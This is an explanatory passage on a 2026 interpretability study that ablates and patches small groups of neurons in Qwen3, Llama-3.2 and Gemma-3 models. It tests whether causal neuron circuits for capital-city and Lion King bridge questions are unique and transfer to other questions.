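The same question applies to neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a demonstration from Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Removing a group of 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba", the hero, and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. The public account doesn't report whether removing fewer neurons would have been enough, or whether removing others could have had the same effect.

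Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The first experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the logit difference, which Yavuz calls the margin, by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, so the effect transferred.

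Yet replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing them removes a nearly constant signal that the model needs, but there is no sign that it carries any information about Paris or Stockholm.

These neurons are stable units by the usual definition because they have the same function on every question, but that function isn't selecting the capital. Swapping in values from other questions can reveal this, while a comparison with random neurons can't.

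### From Scar to Simba with fewer neurons

The second experiment used questions with an intermediate answer, or bridge. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires getting from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and inserted them at the last token of the full question.

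Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 10 or 11 such questions well enough to include, giving 32 combinations of model and question. The patch made the model rank the bridge above the right answer in 28 of them, and the generated answer began with the bridge in 26. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

Changing the preference rarely required the full group. On the *Lion King* question, it took at least four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. On some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

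Such alternatives can exist without special backup neurons. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons change the preference, so three separate subsets can each do this. If the margin is 7, a subset needs eight neurons, and any two subsets of that size must overlap. Yavuz found the same pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. The cut-off of 4 came from looking at the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

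The results also held up well under rephrasing. The subsets with the largest effect on one wording had the largest effect on others, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. To test other questions, Yavuz kept the same 12 neurons but took their values from the new question's own first step. On this scale, 1 means that the patch reduces the margin to zero:

| Model | Original question | Other questions |
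|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.82 | 0.11 |

The group that carries "Simba" therefore isn't a general store for intermediate answers, and it also carries more than "Simba". When Yavuz patched such groups with values from an unrelated full question, the margin still fell by 0.85 to 0.92 on the same scale, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the original answer. The patch from the matching first step also raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1, so it did more than disrupt the original answer.

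A weak effect on other questions doesn't show whether these neurons are stable units. Neurons that represent Simba should have little effect on a question about the Eiffel Tower, and a rephrased question keeps both the film and the reasoning the same. A more informative test would keep Simba as the bridge but ask for something else, such as his mother's name. If patching the same neurons again moved the answer towards "Simba", their content would have carried over to a different question.
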